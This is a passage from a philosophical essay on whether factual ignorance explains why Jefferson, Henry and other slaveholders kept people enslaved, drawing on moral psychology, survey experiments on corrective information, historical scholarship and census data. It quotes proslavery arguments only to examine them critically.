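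Another belief was that emancipation would end in disaster. Jefferson predicted a war of extermination between the races, and he told Coles that freed people would be unable to look after themselves. This belief is the best candidate for the non-moral ignorance explanation, because nearly everyone shares the moral principle behind it, that a catastrophe is worth avoiding. It was also the hardest to correct, because it was a prediction about something no Southern state had tried. But an owner who sincerely feared for the safety of white families was still weighing their lives against other people's freedom, and his prediction doesn't show how he weighed the two.

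The remaining belief was that the economy could not do without slave labour. Boyd and some other realists hold that true moral beliefs match the rules that would produce the most welfare. As Smyth points out, they must therefore allow that slavery might be right in harsh enough conditions. Most of them would rather say that such conditions hardly ever arise, and that people who thought slavery necessary were mistaken about the facts. Some planters may have made that mistake. But an owner who called slavery necessary could easily have meant that his own way of life depended on it. Patrick Henry claimed only that living without slaves would be inconvenient.

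Correcting people's beliefs might not always have helped the enslaved. Smyth argues in *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* that modern belief in human equality grew out of an older belief that all souls are equal before God. Robert Carter III gave religion as one of his reasons for freeing the people he held in slavery. If his theology was false, correcting it would have removed that reason, though he also appealed to justice and might have freed them anyway. Defenders of the poor-information explanation therefore can't assume that every false belief of the period favoured slavery.

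### Factual claims that are really moral ones

Smyth has two main objections to the explanation. One is that words such as "human" often express a moral verdict. He compares this to the abortion debate, in which both sides agree that killing a person is seriously wrong. But defining "person" doesn't avoid the moral dispute, because people decide whether to call a foetus a person partly by deciding how we may treat it.

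His historical example is Peter the Venerable, a twelfth-century French abbot who wrote that he doubted "whether a Jew can be really human". Peter was addressing Jews and demanding that they accept an argument, so he can't have thought that they lacked the ability to reason. He called them less than human because they denied that Jesus was the son of God. He was right that they denied it, and our disagreement with him is about how to treat people who reject a religious claim.

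The objection is a good one against anyone who cites the word "subhuman" as proof of bad biology. It has much less force against someone who cites Jefferson, because one can state and test his claims about sleep and geometry without moral terms. His remark to Coles that people raised in slavery were as incapable as children is less precise, but it is mostly factual too, because one could check whether freed people fed and housed themselves.

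Smyth adds, citing the historian George Fredrickson, that no society looked for detailed psychological reasons for its hostility to other groups until the eighteenth century. Virginians had enslaved Africans for over a hundred years before Jefferson wrote the *Notes*, so theories like his can't explain how slavery began there, though they may have helped to keep it going. Smyth also thinks that the Enlightenment's enthusiasm for the human sciences made moral beliefs more sensitive to facts about intellectual ability. If so, educated men of Jefferson's generation were among the first people for whom the non-moral ignorance explanation had a real chance of being true.

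### Reasons found afterwards

Smyth also objects that people often reach a moral view by feeling and look for facts to support it afterwards. He takes this idea from Nietzsche and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In 2008 Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund claimed that intuition produces "the great majority of moral judgments", and that reasoning does so only rarely, mostly when the first intuition is weak.

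Part of their evidence is what Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. In his best-known case, an interviewer describes a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception and no bad effects. Many people call this wrong and mention harms the story excludes. When the interviewer points that out, they run out of reasons but don't change their verdict.

Critics have questioned whether these people lacked reasons. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman reported in 2015 that their subjects tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, even though the story said it was. Someone who still expects harm has a factual reason to condemn the act, so we can't infer from his verdict what he would think if he were convinced that it did no harm. Other philosophers accept that intuition comes first but deny that this makes moral belief irrational, since a person's earlier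 reasoning and experience can train his intuitions. Smyth grants that intuitions may track the moral truth. Haidt allows reasoning some role, especially when people notice an influence on their judgement that they had missed.

Smyth supposes, for illustration, that 75% of moral beliefs rest on intuition and 25% on factual beliefs. If we pick one moral belief at random from each of two people, the chance that both rest on intuition is about 56% (0.75 × 0.75), and the chance that both rest on factual beliefs is about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). He concludes that factual ignorance can definitely explain away only about 6% of moral disagreements.

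That leaves about 38% of pairs, in which one person relies on intuition and the other on facts. Smyth says in a footnote that factual ignorance can account for some of these disagreements but not all. Correcting the facts may end the dispute if the mistaken person relies on them, but it probably won't if he relies on intuition. So better information might settle somewhere between 6% and 44% of disagreements.

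The multiplication also assumes that the two beliefs are independent, which is unlikely when both people are thinking about the same question. Almost everyone may favour intuition on some questions and the facts on others. The table keeps Smyth's 75% and varies only how closely the two people's beliefs are linked.

| Link between the two beliefs | Both intuitive | One of each | Both factual |
|---|---|---|---|
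| Independent, as Smyth assumes | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Always of the same kind | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Never both factual | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In every row, at least half the pairs are intuitive on both sides, so that part of his conclusion holds if his 75% is right. His 6% is uncertain, because the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 25%.

Smyth considers both parties to a dispute because he wants to know whether they would agree if they had the facts. We want to know whether a slaveholder would have changed his mind, so only his own belief matters. On Smyth's assumption, there is a 25% chance that it rested on facts, however our own beliefs arose. Smyth would say that 25% is too high for slavery, since people's deepest moral convictions are the most tied to emotion. But nobody has measured these figures. Smyth chose 75% as an illustration, and we can't use it to work out which slaveholders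 were in the remaining quarter.

### The reply from reflection

A realist might accept everything Haidt says about intuition and still hope for agreement. Simon Fitzpatrick suggested in 2014 that people absorb the norms of their group without noticing and rarely examine them. Their disagreements might therefore disappear if they examined those norms and worked towards reflective equilibrium, adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together.

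Smyth has three answers to this. First, if only such a process can justify a moral belief, then hardly anyone's opposition to slavery is justified, because hardly anyone reached it that way. Second, the process has to start from judgements that people inherited from the same unreflective culture. Third, Fitzpatrick offers a hope without evidence. Smyth compares this to learning that a red light is shining on an object but still believing the object is red because people might see it as red in normal light.

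These answers are strong against a realist who wants to prove that his present beliefs are justified. They do less to show that Fitzpatrick is wrong about what reflection would do, and Smyth doesn't claim they show this. But Fitzpatrick shifts the blame from factual errors to errors in reasoning, and that explanation fits the founders badly. Henry and Jefferson had examined slavery in writing for years and had condemned it. If their problem was too little reflection, they needed a kind they hadn't already tried.

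### What happens when people learn the facts

Social scientists have tested whether correct information changes living people's views, which nobody can now test on the founders. They ask people to estimate a figure, tell a random half of them the correct one, and then ask everyone about a related policy. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference between their views on the policy is probably due to the correct figure.

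*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (2019), by the political scientists Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, describes seven such experiments that they ran over eleven years. Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one earlier study, which Sides recounts at Good Authority, a political science site, Americans put the foreign-born share of the population at 28% when it was 12%. In the seven experiments, giving people the true figure lowered their estimates but did little to change their attitudes to immigration.

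Hopkins and colleagues gave more detail in a 2016 draft that covered surveys from 2006 to 2010. They asked people whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale from 1 (a lot more) to 5 (a lot fewer). In 2006, people who were corrected were 0.24 points more hostile than people who had only guessed. In 2008, the corrected group was 0.29 points less hostile. In two 2010 surveys combined, with 957 and 906 respondents, the corrected group was 0.10 points more hostile, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The correction also did not work better on the people whose guesses had been furthest off.

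The researchers suggest that people may exaggerate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, and not the other way round. This fits Smyth's account of rationalisation. But few opponents of immigration would say that their view depends on whether immigrants make up 12% or 28% of the population. The experiments show only that their opposition did not rest on one false belief, which was never very likely to be its basis.

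The economists Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth chose a belief with a clearer link to policy. For *Beliefs About Racial Discrimination and Support for Pro-Black Policies* (2021), they surveyed 1,382 people from a panel designed to represent American households. They told respondents about a study in which researchers sent employers identical job applications under different names. Applicants with typically white names had to apply ten times on average to get one callback. Respondents guessed the number for typically Black names, and half of them then learned that it was fifteen.

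People who had guessed fifteen or fewer raised their estimates of discrimination in housing, a related topic the economists used to check whether people had absorbed the information. Yet their support for three policies, including help for qualified Black job-seekers, barely changed, moving by less than 0.03 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). When offered a choice between money for themselves and a donation to a civil rights group, they did give somewhat more to the group, by 0.16 of a standard deviation. Haaland and Roth again found no effect on policy views when they pooled three experiments with 5,220 people.

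Among people who had received no information, those who believed there was more discrimination were also more in favour of the policies. The experiment shows how misleading it can be to infer that the belief produced the support, though a historian who had only these people's letters might well do so.

Haaland and Roth also tested a belief closer to Jefferson's suspicion, the stereotype that Black Americans have a worse work ethic than whites. They recruited 2,999 people online and gave them information that challenged the stereotype. The information did not change their views on the policies.

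### Corrections that worked

Information sometimes changes people's views. In *Labor Market Concerns and Support for Immigration* (2020), Haaland and Roth gave people research evidence that immigration had not harmed workers already in the country. The sample was 3,130, according to the AEA RCT Registry (2017), where economists record their trials. Those who saw the evidence became more favourable to immigration, and more of them signed real petitions. Support for low-skilled immigration rose by 0.14 of a standard deviation, about a quarter of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The change persisted in a follow-up survey that hid its connection with the first. Some opponents' stated worries about jobs were evidently sincere.

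The kind of fact seems to matter a good deal. Ferroni and Stantcheva surveyed Americans about racial inequality and found that beliefs about its causes were the strongest predictors of support for policies to reduce it, which they report their experiments confirmed. People who blame a gap on differences in individual effort see less reason for anyone else to close it. Jefferson and Woolman differed in a similar way. Jefferson thought the condition of slaves could not explain what he took to be their lower ability, while Woolman thought slavery itself had taught white people to see Black people as inferior.

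Newer studies are as mixed as the older ones. *Immigration Is Difficult* (2025) reports that informing voters about immigration policy makes them more favourable to immigration. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2025) found no such change in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?* They asked 962 Americans what share of Mexican immigrants received food stamps, and told half of them that the true figure was about 15%. The correction led those who had guessed too high to lower their estimates, but did not make them more willing to admit immigrants.

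Some of them also lowered the share of Mexican immigrants they thought should be allowed to get food stamps. Among people whose guesses had been far too high, those who weren't corrected put that share at about 43%, and those who learned the truth put it at about 34%. Rovelo and colleagues call this moving the goalposts: when these people learned that immigrants claimed less than they had thought, they decided that immigrants should claim less still.

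If that is right, it is what we should expect of owner E, who had both a false belief and a low regard for other people. But a more innocent explanation is that someone who has just learned that a figure is 15% and not 50% may give lower answers to every question on the subject, without any wish to protect his opinion. The researchers also hadn't planned to look at large overestimates separately. Among everyone who had guessed too high, the drop was under three points and might have been chance. I would not put much weight on the result until someone repeats it.

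### From surveys to slaveholders

We can't infer from these experiments what share of slaveholders would have changed their minds. The respondents read a sentence or two on a screen after years of hearing politicians argue about immigration and race, and many had already taken a side. Idealised reflection might give a planter everything we know about the people he enslaved, including what they thought and felt, and years to take it in. A small effect from one statistic is therefore weak evidence about how much such reflection would change his mind.

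In another way the survey was an easier test than a slaveholder would have faced. The respondents could change their opinion without losing anything, and when Haaland and Roth did ask them to give something up, it was a few dollars. A Virginia planter who changed his mind about emancipation stood to lose much of his wealth, so we might expect him to resist the conclusion more stubbornly, or to accept it and do nothing.

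The experiments do show that people can give up a false belief and keep the opinion that seemed to rest on it. This happens often enough that nobody should assume step three of the argument. The study of immigration and jobs shows that people can also change their opinion when they give up the false belief. Each case therefore needs its own evidence, and we have some for two of the founders.

### Franklin and Jefferson again

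Franklin fits the explanation better than any other founder discussed here. He revised his low opinion of Black people's abilities after seeing Black children learn, which is much more vivid than a statistic, and in old age he led an abolition society. This sequence is promising support for the view that better information improves people's moral views.

His visit to the school wasn't enough to end his slaveholding, which continued long afterwards. In those years he met abolitionists, lived through a revolution fought in the name of liberty, and saw opinion in Pennsylvania change around him. The visit may still have been a necessary step, because a man who thinks other people naturally stupid and dishonest may never take their claims seriously.

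Jefferson is harder to fit into the argument, because it is meant to explain the belief that slavery was just, and he never believed that. His judgment of slavery did not depend on his suspicions about Black ability, because he held that a person's talent did not determine their rights.

Jefferson's mistake was narrower. He believed that an owner should keep the people he held until the state could free them all and send them away. That belief rested partly on factual beliefs. He told Coles that freed people would be unable to support themselves, and we can apply both tests to that prediction.

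Suppose first that enslaved people really could not look after themselves. Our values would then have required someone to look after them, and Jefferson did tell Coles to feed, clothe and protect them. But our values would not have allowed the protector to keep the profits of their work, or to sell more than a hundred of them, as Jefferson did. So even if he was right about the facts, we disagree with him about what an owner could take in return for his care.

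If Jefferson had learned that freedom did not harm the people Coles wanted to free, he could have given Coles his blessing to go to Illinois. It is much less certain that he would have freed the people he himself enslaved, because he would still have had his debts and his wish to keep the races apart. That wish may have rested partly on his theories about race, in which case learning the truth about race might have weakened it, but he never said what fact would have made him give it up.

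## Self-serving belief, avoided knowledge and weakness of will

Jefferson's belief that freed people could not look after themselves was false, and it was also convenient, because it let him keep people enslaved while thinking of himself as their protector. The division into errors of fact and errors of value fits such a case badly. He made an ordinary factual error if he believed it because of what he had seen, but if he believed it because it let him keep his property, his factual error came from what he valued.

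The made-up figures from the table of owners show how similar the two kinds of error can be. Freedom is really worth 100 to the enslaved person. Suppose a new owner, F, gives that person's welfare a full weight of 1, but lowers his estimate of freedom's benefit by 3 units for every unit that freeing the person would cost him. At a cost of 30, F expects a benefit of only 10, for a total of −20, so he keeps the person enslaved. At a cost of 20, he expects a benefit of 40 and frees the person. His turning point is a cost of 25.

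An owner who knows the truth but gives the other person a weight of 0.25 has the same turning point, because he counts the benefit as 25. In general, an owner who takes k units off his estimate for each unit of cost acts exactly like a well-informed owner with a weight of 1/(1 + k). Their behaviour would differ only if someone convinced F of the truth and kept him convinced. F would then free people at any cost below 100, while the well-informed owner would go on as before.

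### Choosing not to know

One way to protect a convenient belief is to avoid finding out whether it is true. In *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994), the moral philosopher Michele Moody-Adams called this affected ignorance, which she defined as "choosing not to know what one can and should know". She thought it sometimes consists simply in refusing to consider whether a practice one takes part in might be wrong. She rejected the view that some cultures make their members unable to see that slavery is wrong. She argued that anyone who can form a sentence can also form its negation, and so can ask whether society might do without slaves.

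Wieland (2016), in *Willful Ignorance*, examines four of her examples. A torturer gives his methods harmless names, a banker insists on not hearing how her bank makes its profits, a mother doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, and a university administrator refuses to investigate a complaint of harassment. All four could easily find out the truth, and should. Their motives differ. The banker wants the profits to continue, the administrator wants to protect the university's image and her own, and the mother loves her son. But Wieland concludes that knowing would be inconvenient for all of them. He thinks a slaveholder could have two of these motives at once, wanting both to keep her workers and to think well of herself.

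The main objection is that the truth may not have been easy to find. Moody-Adams says the affectedly ignorant person avoids something that would be "easy to know but for that choice". Benson, in *Culture and Responsibility* (2001), doubts that this describes Aristotle, who had every incentive not to examine slavery but examined it anyway and got it wrong. Benson points out that oppression makes the evidence against it hard to see. An aristocrat who never worked beside slaves saw little of what they could do. A man born into Greek slavery might also have taken it for a fact of nature, and Benson finds it even less plausible that the slave was choosing not to know.

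Benson's objection has much less force in Virginia. Jorati's *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (2025) shows how often writers of the period answered the claim of natural inferiority. Benjamin Rush, a Philadelphia physician who later signed the Declaration of Independence, argued in 1773 that slavery itself produced the vices that whites complained of in slaves. In 1774 the English preacher John Wesley compared enslaved people with Africans who had stayed in Africa, and reported that those in Africa were in no way inferior to Europeans. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved himself, asked in 1789 whether anyone had taken pains to teach Africans the languages and customs of the Europeans who judged them. In South Carolina, a 1740 law fined anyone who taught a slave to write. Oppression did hide evidence against natural inferiority there,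 as Benson says, but the people who profited from the oppression were responsible for hiding it.

Even so, affected ignorance describes the famous founders only in part. Henry had asked whether slavery was wrong and concluded that it was. Jefferson asked for evidence of Black ability and got it, but found a reason to discount each example. He may have held unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence, a habit that is harder to notice in oneself than refusing to look. Freedman allows for such cases in *Knowing Better*, arguing that much motivated ignorance isn't wilful, but that people can still be culpable for it if their advantages harm others and the facts are easy to know.

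Antislavery arguments could also become useful to slaveholders. Jorati finds that some writers of the period opposed immediate abolition because, they argued, slavery had left enslaved people unfit for freedom. Jefferson made a similar argument to Coles. Each step of this reasoning might seem honest, and its conclusion let slaveholders keep everything they had.

### White ignorance

Affected ignorance is something a person does, but the philosopher Charles Mills wanted a term for ignorance that a whole society produces. In "White Ignorance", his chapter in *Race and Epistemologies of Ignorance* (2007), he used the phrase for false beliefs, and the absence of true ones, where white racism or white domination is a central cause. White ignorance includes a white person's ignorance of African cities when his schoolbooks left them out to make conquest look benevolent, but not his ignorance of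 the distance to a star.

Mills allowed that a person who holds these falsehoods may be neither racist nor acting in bad faith, since he may have learned them from people who were. He also accepted that Black people can absorb them, that not every white person has them, and that they change over time. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, nevertheless worries that the idea presents white consciousness and white advantage as uniform. The founding generation gives that worry some support. Woolman and Coles were white, and Coles grew up among slaveholders in Jefferson's own county, but whatever produced Jefferson's beliefs did not produce the same ones in them.

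Mills's idea also shows why it is hard to call a particular man's belief self-serving. A boy raised on a plantation might have believed that Black people were naturally inferior because every adult he trusted had told him so. The belief served the interests of the people who first spread it, and it would serve his own once he inherited the plantation, but he could have picked it up innocently.

### Did slavery produce the belief?

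On that account, somebody must have had a reason to spread the belief. The historian Barbara Fields argues in *Slavery, Race and Ideology in the United States of America* (1990) that Americans enslaved Africans first and came to think them an inferior race later, because they were holding them as slaves in a country that declared liberty a natural right.

Her account begins in the 1620s, when English servants bound for a term of years did most of the work in Virginia's first tobacco boom. Masters bought and sold them, bet them at cards, and sometimes beat them to death without being punished. An African slave for life cost twice as much as an English servant for five years and would probably die before the five years were up, so few planters bought one. From the 1660s people lived longer, fewer servants came, and those who finished their terms became a large class of poor, armed and angry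 freedmen. Some of them rebelled in 1676 and burned the capital. Planters now saw slaves, who could never claim land or the rights of Englishmen, as cheaper and safer than servants.

Fields finds little talk of race in the early laws. When Maryland's legislators complained in 1664 about women who married slaves, they called them "freeborne English women", not white women, and worried about the masters' property in the children. Race became a full explanation for slavery only with the Revolution. Russian nobles also believed their serfs were naturally inferior, and some thought serfs had black bones. But nobody in Russia claimed that all men were created equal, so Russians didn't need such a thorough theory of why some were not. The Americans did, and Fields says their racial ideology was as much the founders' invention as the United States was. She thinks people find an arrangement natural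 once they have acted it out for long enough, and she doesn't regard the founders as liars or even as simply hypocrites.

Other historians argue that prejudice came first. Degler (1959), in *Slavery and the Genesis of American Race Prejudice*, argued that colonists discriminated against Black people before the law made them slaves. Winthrop Jordan, in *White Over Black* (1968), collected remarks by Elizabethan Englishmen about the colour, customs and supposed lust of Africans, most of them made before England had slave colonies. He concluded that in Virginia slavery and prejudice "generated each other". A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* (1974) accepted much of Jordan's evidence but doubted that travellers' tales predicted how people would behave once they met. The reviewer noted that Black and white workers in seventeenth-century Virginia ran away together and joined the same uprisings.

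Fields has more difficulty explaining why traders took slaves from Africa rather than Europe. According to SlaveVoyages' *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, taking slaves in Europe would have been much cheaper than sending ships to Africa, yet no one seriously considered it. Self-interest alone would have led traders to enslave Europeans. Fields answers that English labourers had, through centuries of struggle, won customs and laws that protected them even in Virginia, while Africans had no such history there. She adds that Cromwell sold Irish captives in Barbados, so sharing a colour did not protect people. David Eltis, a historian of the slave trade, told Time that societies enslave outsiders and seldom their own members, and that slavery is likely to be harsher for outsiders where insiders are freer. Planters could have drawn this distinction without a theory of race.

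Fields is more convincing about the theory than about the line. Hardly anyone in Virginia in 1660 needed to believe that Africans couldn't reason, but Jefferson had a use for the idea because he had written that all men are created equal. This is still a claim about a society, and we would need a different kind of evidence to show that a particular planter, or a generation of them, held the belief because it suited them.

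### Evidence or stake

People who see more counterexamples to an honestly mistaken belief should hold it less firmly, however much they own. A self-serving belief should be strongest among people who would lose the most by giving it up, and it should strengthen as their stake grows, even if the evidence against it is growing too.

The American states offer a rough test, because their people had argued over the same declaration of rights and could read the same pamphlets, but slavery was worth far more in some states than in others. The first federal census, in 1790, counted nearly 700,000 enslaved people, about 18% of the population.

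| State | Enslaved share in 1790 | Main step towards abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont | under 0.1% | constitution of 1777 |
| Massachusetts | 0% | court rulings by 1783 |
| New Hampshire | 0.1% | constitution of 1783, by a disputed reading |
| Pennsylvania | 0.9% | gradual law, 1780 |
| Connecticut | 1.2% | gradual law, 1784 |
| Rhode Island | 1.4% | gradual law, 1784 |
| New Jersey | 6.2% | gradual law, 1804 |
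| New York | 6.3% | gradual law, 1799 |
| Delaware | 15.0% | none before the Civil War |
| North Carolina | 25.5% | none before the Civil War |
| Maryland | 32.2% | none before the Civil War |
| Georgia | 35.5% | none before the Civil War |
| Virginia, without Kentucky | 39.1% | none before the Civil War |
| South Carolina | 43.0% | none before the Civil War |

Every state below 7% had acted by 1804, and no state at 15% or above acted before the Civil War. Even within the North, the two states with the most to lose acted last. Abolition itself partly explains the low figures, since most of the northern measures came before the census. But estimates for 1770 put the states in a similar order, with Black people making up about 2% of the population in Massachusetts, 12% in New York and 42% in Virginia.

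Two states fit less well. Rhode Island's share in 1770 was about 6%, close to New Jersey's 7%, yet it passed its law twenty years earlier. In Delaware, private owners freed so many people that fewer than 2% of the population remained enslaved in 1860, but the legislature still would not abolish slavery.

Changes within one state are better evidence, because more of the background stays the same. In 1782 Virginia let owners free people by deed or will. Some did, and the free Black population rose from a few thousand at most to nearly 13,000 in 1790 and over 30,000 in 1810. After an 1806 law required most newly freed people to leave the state, the growth of the free Black population fell from 52% between 1800 and 1810 to 21% over the next decade. Most owners had not freed people while it was easy, and the number of people enslaved in Virginia grew by about 100,000 between 1790 and 1810.

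Slaveholders' financial stake in slavery then grew. In 1793 Eli Whitney built his cotton gin, which separated the fibre from the seed. Americans grew about 3,000 bales of cotton in 1790, 73,000 in 1800 and 732,000 in 1830. Virginia grew little cotton, but its slaveholders could sell people to the planters who did. Meanwhile, evidence mounted against Jefferson's prediction that freedom would ruin the freed. The number of free Black Americans, most of whom were supporting themselves, rose from about 60,000 in 1790 to 320,000 in 1830. People who honestly believed the prediction should have become less sure of it. Instead, leading Southerners went from apologising for slavery to praising it, as Calhoun did in 1837.

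### What else could explain the pattern

Fear also explains much of the pattern. A man who sincerely expected a race war would have feared it more in South Carolina than in Connecticut, so the enslaved share of the population tracks both the danger he saw and the money he stood to lose. White Southerners also had new evidence of danger. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804, and in 1800 an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned a revolt in Richmond. Virginia passed its 1806 restriction after both events.

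South Carolina's conduct counts against fear as the main explanation. In December 1803, weeks before Haiti declared its independence, the legislature reopened the African slave trade, and traders landed about 40,000 people in Charleston before Congress closed the trade in 1808. Men who mainly feared the people they enslaved are unlikely to have imported more. Virginia's 1778 ban on imports is consistent with fear, but also with self-interest, since its owners already had more workers than they needed and gained when slaves became scarcer elsewhere.

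The laws are also poor evidence of what people believed, because they depended on who held political power. Where slavery was profitable, slaveholders controlled the legislature. Pennsylvania had many Quakers, whose religion had turned against slavery before the Revolution. Contempt for Black people also persisted where slavery declined. In 1821 New York kept a property requirement for Black voters while dropping it for white ones, and in 1838 Pennsylvania took the vote from Black men altogether. White Northerners may have had other stakes, in jobs or status, but if any advantage counts as a stake, no result of the test could count against self-serving belief as an explanation.

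The figures support the limited conclusion that willingness to end slavery was closely tied to how much ending it would cost. Confidence that slavery was good for the enslaved seems to have been tied to that cost too. Belief in Black inferiority was common among people with and without plantations to defend. That belief could be sincere and inherited, but the conclusion that slavery must therefore continue appealed mostly to people who would lose by ending it.

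### Knowing better and doing nothing

If Henry's confession to Pleasants was sincere, he needed no self-serving belief and had no relevant fact left to learn. It is also not clear that his values were wrong, because he ranked virtue above convenience. He seems to have known what he ought to do but not done it.

Some philosophers doubt that people can act against their own sincere judgement. Socrates argues in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody knowingly chooses the worse course. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, held that someone who sincerely judges that he ought to do a thing, and is able to, will do it. If he doesn't, he may be using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what respectable people say. Henry's remark that every thinking man rejected slavery in speculation could be read that way. But he also accused himself in a private letter, which convention doesn't easily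 explain. Most people have also eaten, drunk or put off something against their own sincere judgement, and a theory that rules this out has to explain away much ordinary experience.

A better objection grants that weakness of will exists but denies that it lasts for 26 years. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared weakness to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to a wasting disease, which is always there. Economists similarly infer people's preferences from their repeated choices. Henry could have freed someone on any day after the law of 1782. If he chose otherwise every time, the objection goes, we should judge what he valued most by his conduct, because his letter shows only what he liked to think he valued.

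Yet a person can rank things correctly and still fail every day to act on that ranking. Suppose Henry valued another person's freedom at 50 and his own loss from granting it at 30, but halved everything that lay in the future. If he acted today, he would bear the full loss of 30 now for a later benefit that felt like 25, so he would put it off. If he considered acting next year, he would halve both figures, and 25 would outweigh 15. Each year he would sincerely intend to act the next year, and he would never do so.

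A man who wanted to free his slaves but was too weak to give them up now would gladly sign a paper today that took effect later. Robert Carter's deed of gift freed people on a timetable, and Washington's will freed people once he and his wife no longer needed them. Henry could have done the same. In 1773 he had pleaded the inconvenience of living without slaves. That inconvenience would end with his death, yet his will passed nearly all of them on to his family. The law gave his widow a claim to some of them, and he had many children to provide for. Those are reasons of a sort, but they are not temptations he was too weak to resist. Weakness may explain why he did not act in 1783 or 1790, but it does much less to explain his will.

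### Evidence, motive and self-control

Evidence is the right remedy for an honest mistake, as it was for Franklin's opinion of Black children. It may also change owner F's mind, but as long as freeing people would cost him money, he has a motive to doubt each new report or, if he accepts it, to find another objection. A weak-willed man needs help keeping to a decision he has already made. Yudkowsky's proposal would ask what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, which might help a man like Henry if he meant what he wrote in his letter. It offers less to Jefferson, who felt no duty to free his own slaves and so had not failed to keep a resolution.

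Owner F needs someone to remove his motive for shading his estimate. If freeing a person costs him nothing, that motive is gone and he sees the full benefit of 100. Northern legislators partly did this. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed no one who was already a slave, and it let owners keep children born to enslaved women afterwards as servants until they were 28, so the children's own labour covered much of the cost of freeing them. Such a bargain can end slavery without improving anyone's values. Owner B, who knows the truth and counts the other person's welfare at a fifth of his own, would also free people once the cost fell below 20, without valuing their welfare any more than before.

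## Wrong values, and why conduct alone cannot prove them

Owner B in the earlier table has no false beliefs, but he gives the welfare of the person he enslaves only a fifth of the weight he gives his own. If any of the founders were like him, their values were wrong. "Wrong" can mean three things here, each giving us a very different reason to hope that reflection would have helped.

### Wrong by which standard?

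A moral realist can say that B's weight of 0.2 is false. On this view, B is mistaken even if everyone he knows agrees with him, and even if he would still approve of 0.2 after a thousand years of reflection. This is the strongest charge against him, but it leaves open whether he could ever discover his mistake.

Someone who doubts that there are such truths can say that, by our values, B gives too little weight to the person he enslaves. We care about that person, and we would stop B if we could. But B can likewise say that, by his values, we care too much about people who don't matter to him. Our disapproval also has no role in a method for working out where B's own values lead.

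B's weight may also be wrong by his own deeper values. Suppose he believes that equal suffering matters equally, whoever suffers it, and would give up most of his other opinions before that one. If he applied this principle to the person he holds in slavery, he would give that person's welfare a weight of 1, and his total would rise from −10 to +70. Sound reasoning would correct him, so his error is in his reasoning, not his values. If we judge people only by their own deeper values, we will never find a value error, because a low weight that conflicts with B's deeper values is a reasoning error, and one that fits them is no error by that standard.

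Judging the founders by their own deeper values assumes that equality was deeper than whatever competed with it, such as a family's property or the wish for a white republic. The approach is attractive because they wrote so much against their own conduct. Jefferson declared all men equal, and he later told Grégoire that talent is no measure of rights. But a man who believes that all men have equal rights and that he may keep his slaves can become consistent by giving up either belief. We could tell which is deeper only by seeing which he kept when he could no longer keep both. Jefferson and Washington put off that choice by hoping for a general emancipation later, but some leading slaveholders of the next generation made it.

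### Giving up equality to keep slavery

In February 1837 John C. Calhoun urged the Senate to refuse even to receive antislavery petitions. His speech, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Slavery a Positive Good*, begins by objecting to debate itself, warning that even the most unquestionable right becomes doubtful once people accept it as "a subject of controversy". He then called slavery "a positive good" for both races and defended this with factual claims. He said that Black people in the South had reached a more civilised condition than ever before, and that an old or sick slave, cared for among his family, was far better off than a pauper in a European poorhouse. He added that in every wealthy society one class lived on the labour of another.

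Better information could have answered some of this. But Calhoun had already said that slavery, "be it good or bad", was so interwoven with Southern society that destroying it would destroy white Southerners as a people. If he meant that, he would not have given up slavery on learning that it was bad for the enslaved. He was still making a false prediction, but it was about what would happen to his own people.

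James Henry Hammond, a planter and former governor of South Carolina, rejected as "ridiculously absurd" what he called Jefferson's dogma that "all men are born equal". He did so in *Letter to an English Abolitionist* (1845), written to Thomas Clarkson, who had helped to end the British slave trade. Hammond wrote that he couldn't remember a single moral truth that everyone accepted. He complained that abolitionist agitation had forced masters to rule more by fear and less by affection, and said they would keep tightening their hold because "we are determined to continue masters".

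Jefferson had written that most people were not born with saddles on their backs, nor a favoured few born booted and spurred to ride them. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian, replied in *Sociology for the South* (1854) that it was nearer the truth to say that some were born with saddles and others with boots and spurs, "and the riding does them good". In his next book, *Cannibals All*, reprinted by Teaching American History, he rejected the Declaration's claim that governments get their just powers from the consent of the governed. He also thought that free labourers in the North would be better off with masters who had to look after them and were entitled to what they produced.

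Jefferson lived with a contradiction between equality and slavery, which Calhoun and Hammond removed by rejecting equality. Their choice counts against the hope that slaveholders were egalitarians underneath and only needed to think more consistently. It also fits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's doubts about how far moral argument by itself could move slaveholders. But Calhoun and Hammond made their careers after the cotton boom, when slavery was worth far more, and a man with a great deal to lose may pick the consistent position that costs him least. Robert Carter and Edward Coles removed the same contradiction by giving up their slaves, so we could not have predicted from consistency alone which way Jefferson would go.

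These men also all claimed that slavery was good for the people enslaved, and none openly said that those people didn't matter. The claim would have been irrelevant if they gave the enslaved no weight, unless they were only trying to persuade readers who did. Hammond even named a fact that would change his mind. He wrote that if slavery were contrary to God's will, it would be a sin, and every owner would have to free his slaves. He thought that Leviticus and the apostles had settled the question in his favour.

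Hammond offered to change his mind if he was shown to have misread the Bible. Taken at his word, he needed only a better reading of it. But in *Slavery in the Light of Political Science*, a fuller text of the same letter, he added that abolitionists who would not accept his reading had set up a law of their own, and that he must stop reasoning with them on the subject. He was therefore refusing to discuss the Bible's meaning with the people most likely to show him that he had misread it.

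### Knowing that the victim is human

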